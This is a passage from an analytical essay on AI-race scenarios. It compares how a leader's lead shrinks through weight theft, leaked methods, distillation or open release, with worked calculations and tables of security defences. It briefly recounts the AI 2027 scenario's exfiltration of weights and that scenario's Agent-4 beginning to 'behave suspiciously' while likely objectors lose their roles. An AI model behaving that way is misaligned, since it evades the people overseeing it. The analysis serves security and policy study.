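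Both sides could support publishing methods, since Narayanan and Kapoor want outsiders to be able to study AI and the AI Futures Project wants them to be able to check it. They disagree about releasing model weights. If the AI Futures Project is right about superintelligence, openly releasing a superintelligent model's weights could put it beyond anyone's control. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a ban on open releases to fail and to leave defenders with weaker tools.

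## What happens to the lead and to security advice if the channel changes?

Each scenario's security advice mostly follows from the channel its writers treat as decisive.

| Scenario | Decisive channel | Assumed lead | Main security advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Leaked methods, with theft of weights as a later danger | A year or two if methods stay secret, a month or two if they leak | Limit methods to dozens of people per lab now, and start work on protecting weights |
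| *AI 2027* | Theft of weights | Six months before the theft, two months after it | None directly, because it is a forecast; the story implies guarding weights against states before models speed up research |
| Anthropic's *2028* | Distillation, together with evasion of chip controls | 12 to 24 months if the US closes both routes, a few months if it doesn't | Enforce chip controls, restrict access to models and punish distillation |
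| Take-off (one of the five European futures) | Open release | Months | Prepare defences against misuse of models that anyone can download |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | None; a secret project with stolen weights is among the main threats | None, because both countries keep to a common ceiling | Publish methods, guard weights against states and inspect data centres |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | Replication and open release | None that lasts | Limit the damage from dangerous models instead of trying to stop their spread |

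Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project both expect methods to leak easily, but Aschenbrenner wants labs to hide their methods and the AI Futures Project wants developers to publish them. They disagree because they assume different things about what a rival could do with a leaked method. In *Situational Awareness*, a rival can use a leaked method on every chip it owns, whereas in *Plan A*, inspectors limit how many chips a secret project can use.

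The leads in the table range from about a month to two years, depending partly on whether the transfer is one-off or continuing.

### One race, three followers

An invented example shows how much the channel alone can change a lead. Its two main speeds are the progress multipliers that *AI 2027* gives for August 2027, which are 25 for OpenBrain and 10 for DeepCent. The other inputs are illustrative assumptions, and all speeds stay constant during the race.

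The leader makes 25 months of ordinary algorithmic progress each calendar month, so it makes 75 months of progress in three months. It might face any of three rivals.

A thief copies the leader's weights on the first day and then works alone at a multiplier of 10. In three months it makes 30 months of ordinary progress, 45 fewer than the leader's 75. At a multiplier of 25, the leader makes 45 months of progress in 45 ÷ 25 = 1.8 calendar months, so the thief is 1.8 months behind.

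A follower with a spy receives everything the leader learns one month late, so it is always one month behind the leader, a gap equal to 25 months of ordinary progress.

An isolated follower gets nothing from the leader, and its weaker models give it a multiplier of only 1.5. It starts six months behind, which is six months of ordinary progress if the leader worked at ordinary speed until the race began. Over the next three months, the follower makes 4.5 months of progress while the leader makes 75, so the gap grows to 6 + 75 − 4.5 = 76.5 months of ordinary progress. The follower has then reached the level the leader had 1.5 months before the race began, so it is 4.5 months behind in calendar time.

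| Follower | Ordinary progress still to make up | Calendar months behind | Months to catch up if the leader stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | 45 months | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Follower with a spy | 25 months | 1 | 1 |
| Isolated follower | 76.5 months | 4.5 | 51 |

The isolated follower's lag fell from 6 calendar months to 4.5, even though the progress it had to make up grew from 6 months to 76.5. The lag is the time the leader took to cover the ground between them, and the leader now covers in a week what used to take it almost six months. So far the lag has fallen because the follower has been retracing ground that the leader covered slowly. After one more month the follower reaches the leader's starting level, and from then on its lag grows by 0.94 months every month.

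A leader deciding whether to stop for safety work needs the last column more than the lag. In October of *AI 2027*, opponents of a slowdown warn that DeepCent is just two months behind. That may understate the time OpenBrain has. OpenBrain's multiplier rose from 10 in June to 25 in August, so it made between 20 and 50 months of ordinary progress in those two months. At a multiplier of 10, DeepCent would need two to five months to match that. Five months is a generous estimate of OpenBrain's time, because DeepCent would speed up as its models improved.

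The comparison between the thief and the follower with a spy depends on how quickly the spy delivers. If the delay were three months instead of one, the follower with a spy would finish the three months 3 months behind and 75 months of ordinary progress short, which is worse than the thief. But the thief's copy keeps ageing. At constant speeds, the thief's lag is

months since the theft × (1 − thief's speed ÷ leader's speed)

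which comes to 0.6 months for every month that passes. The two followers draw level after five months, and after a year the thief is 7.2 months behind while the other is still 3 months behind. A theft of weights therefore matters most if the important decisions come soon afterwards, as in *AI 2027*, where the vote follows the theft by eight months. Leaks matter more in a race that lasts for years.

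The formula also gives a rough estimate of what a theft would do in the better of Anthropic's two versions of 2028, in which the United States has about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Suppose that each country ran a single project and AI did all the research, so that research speed was proportional to compute. A Chinese project that stole the best American model would be level with the Americans that day and about 11 months behind a year later. Chip controls would let the Americans rebuild their lead, but the theft would still have erased 12 to 24 months of it. None of Anthropic's three recommendations covers the security of model weights.

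### When neither side knows the other's speed

The example assumes that each side knows how fast the other is moving. A commenter in an online discussion of stolen models worked through a case where neither side knows this.

A leader has a system that can automate 90 percent of AI research. At full speed, the leader needs four months to train a much better system and four more to get close to superintelligence. The follower has the same weights but a fifth of the compute, so each step takes 20 months. On these best guesses, the leader finishes in 8 months and the follower in 40.

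The leader isn't sure of its own speed, however, and its 80 percent range is two to eight months for each of its steps. It knows even less about the follower, so it allows 5 to 80 months for each of the follower's steps. The follower expects 10 to 40 months for each of its own steps and 1 to 16 for each of the leader's. The commenter concludes that both sides think the follower could easily win. Both would regard losing as nearly as bad as extinction, and neither could verify the other's promise to spend half its compute on safety.

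"Easily" is too strong, because the commenter applies the range for one step to both. Doubling the figures gives the leader 4 to 16 months by its own estimate and the follower 10 to 160. The ranges still overlap, but the follower wins only if the leader takes more than 10 months and the follower takes less than 16.

The commenter's main point still holds after that correction. Without the weights, the follower would need about 18 months to build a comparable system, and the leader could be fairly confident that it would take at least 12.

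| | Follower has the weights | Follower doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's best guess of its final lead | 32 months | 50 months |
| Time the leader can safely count on before the follower finishes | 10 months | 22 months |

The theft shortens the expected lead by about a third, but it cuts the time a cautious leader can rely on by more than half, from 22 months to 10. With 22 months, the leader could give half its compute to safety work, finish in 16 months and still have time to negotiate. Finishing takes 8 months even at full speed, so a 10-month lead leaves almost no slack.

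Another participant argued that better security could make a race worse, because a government that can't see its rival's model may assume the worst and invest more, leading its rival to notice and do the same. The participant compared this with nuclear weapons, where counting the other side's warheads can calm both sides, and thought the best outcome might be for the major powers to have access to one another's models. The first commenter answered that counting warheads doesn't give anyone more of them, whereas a country that obtains a rival's model can use it to build the next one.

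The two also discussed giving the rival limited access through an API. The rival could then test the model without holding the weights, but it would have to believe that it was testing the leader's strongest model. It could also use this access to distil the model, so a leader worried about copying would have to ration it. *Plan A* relies on inspectors instead, which requires a treaty.

### Which defence closes which channel?

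None of the usual defences covers more than part of the problem, and none stops a rival from publishing its own weights.

| Defence | What it narrows | What it leaves open | Main cost to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre security | Theft of weights | Leaked methods, distillation, rivals' releases, replication | Years of building, and more trouble serving customers |
| Staff vetting and compartments | Leaked methods, and insider help with theft | Hacking without an insider, distillation, rivals' releases, replication | Slower research and fewer possible recruits |
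| Account checks | Distillation | Theft, leaks, rivals' releases, replication | Inconvenience for honest customers |
| Withholding models | Distillation | Theft, leaks, rivals' releases, replication | Revenue and the goodwill of allies |
| Export controls on chips | Replication, and what a follower can do with anything it obtains | Every form of transfer | Lost sales for chipmakers, and more reason for rivals to make their own chips |

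Data-centre security and staff vetting guard against some of the same thefts. In *AI 2027*, Chinese hackers reach Agent-2's weights through the account of an OpenBrain administrator, who may be helping them willingly, under coercion or without knowing it. About 25 servers each send out roughly 4 percent of the file, slowly enough to avoid a visible surge in traffic. The active part of the operation takes less than two hours. Much tighter limits on outgoing data would have prevented this theft, and closer control over administrators might have too.

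Protecting weights also helps protect methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat adequate security for weights as a precondition for securing methods. A company that isolated its staff but guarded its weights poorly would still lose some of its methods to anyone who stole the weights.

Some defences take much longer to put in place than others. Arnold (2025) argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that secure data centres take years to build, while models improve in months. Arnold would leave low-risk models alone and place the riskiest ones in data centres that the government audits, with federal vetting for staff and state secrecy for weights and methods. The government would share the cost. These measures address theft and leaks, but if a company sold access to such a model, others could still distil it.

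Arnold's "years" are hard to reconcile with Dean's estimate that a top-priority effort could go from SL3 to SL5 in about 12 months, unless AI does much of the work. By contrast, a company can tighten its account checks within weeks. A company that is unsure which channel will matter most has good reason to start early on buildings and clearances, because it can't add those quickly if it guesses wrong. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give similar advice to companies that think they may eventually need the highest security levels.

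Staff vetting may hold back research the most. The fourth of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' five levels would ban AI coding assistants that run on outside machines and require two people to be present when anyone accesses the most sensitive material. Employees would have to report relationships and take holidays, partly so that a colleague doing their job could notice anything odd. At the fifth level, nobody could work in more than one of the most secret compartments, although AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several. The experts the team consulted mostly agreed that strong measures against states are necessary and expensive, but disagreed about whether the protection would be worth it for a particular company.

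*AI 2027* describes another drawback of tighter security. After the theft, the government requires clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models. Some foreigners and people with suspect political views lose their roles, and so do people sympathetic to AI safety, because officials fear they might become whistleblowers. OpenBrain can do without them as researchers because AI does most of the work by then, but they include the people most likely to object when Agent-4 begins to behave suspiciously. The vetting also misses a spy who isn't a Chinese national, whom officials catch only by wiretapping employees.

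Withholding models hurts relations with allies as well as revenue. In AI 2027, OpenBrain had promised to let Britain's AI safety institute test its models before deployment, but it counts only public release as deployment, so the British government learns nothing about Agent-3. When a newspaper reveals Agent-4, allied governments realise that they have seen only obsolete models, and European leaders call for a pause. A leader that withholds its best models for security reasons may therefore lose some support for export controls, which depend on allies that make chips and chipmaking equipment.

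### Do followers switch channels?

A defence gains less if the follower responds by putting more effort into another channel. In the earlier example based on Commey's rates, a follower waits an average of two years by theft alone, four years by distillation alone and 16 months by both. Ending theft would raise the wait to four years, a gain of 32 months. But if the follower then moved the freed money and people into distillation and doubled the rate at which it succeeds, the wait would be two years, a gain of only 8 months. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how much effort followers can move in this way.

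The clearest evidence of switching concerns chips. The United States restricts sales of its best chips to China, and federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers there, according to Anthropic. The company also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, which American controls don't prevent because they cover the sale of chips but not their remote use. These cases suggest that Chinese companies that can't buy the chips switch to other sources of compute, but they don't show that a company blocked from one channel of transfer will turn to another.

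Anthropic presents distillation as a further way around the controls. This is plausible because copying shifts some of the computing onto the rival's servers. But labs with plenty of chips also distil, and the accused companies might have copied American models even if they could have bought any chip they wanted. A former ByteDance researcher cited in the paper gives a different motive, saying that distillation spares a lab from investing in its own data pipeline. Evidence that Chinese labs copied noticeably more after each new restriction would strengthen Anthropic's case, but the companies' disclosures don't go back far enough to show whether they did.

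Controls and secrecy might also push followers to do more of their own research. Anthropic acknowledges this worry among some observers but answers that Chinese labs are not innovating enough to make up for their shortage of compute. It adds that Beijing began its big chip programmes years before the controls. That is good evidence that the controls didn't create the programmes, but the controls could still have made Beijing spend more on them or made Chinese companies more willing to buy domestic chips.

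The commenter in the AI Futures Project's launch discussion who wanted strict limits on sharing AI research accepted that secrecy had a similar drawback, since an American-only ban on sending research abroad would encourage other governments to invest more in their own. The commenter also thought that most past advances spread because researchers gave them away, as Google did with its paper on the transformer, the basic design of today's language models. If so, a follower that lost access to American papers would have to replace a great deal of research, and extra spending might take years to make up for the loss.

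Withholding models should make theft more attractive, since rivals can no longer buy access to them. There have been few opportunities to check this. One was Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview. No public evidence shows that anyone tried to steal the model, but an attempt might have stayed secret.

A change in one channel can also affect how well companies guard their models. Dean expected American companies to give security a lower priority in 2025, partly because DeepSeek had brought open models close to the frontier. When a rival's free model is nearly as good as the best closed one, a thief gains little by stealing the closed model, and its owner has less reason to guard it. If the gap then widened, as it would in a fast takeoff, the closed model's weights would become valuable before the owner had built the defences. OpenBrain is in roughly this position in early 2027.

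Closing one route sometimes weakens the others. Chip controls reduce what a follower can do with anything it obtains, so switching to another form of transfer doesn't get it around a chip shortage. It can only do that by finding other chips or models that need fewer of them. The controls may do less against distillation. Distillation takes far less data than pre-training, so they probably limit the training of a good base model more than the distillation itself.
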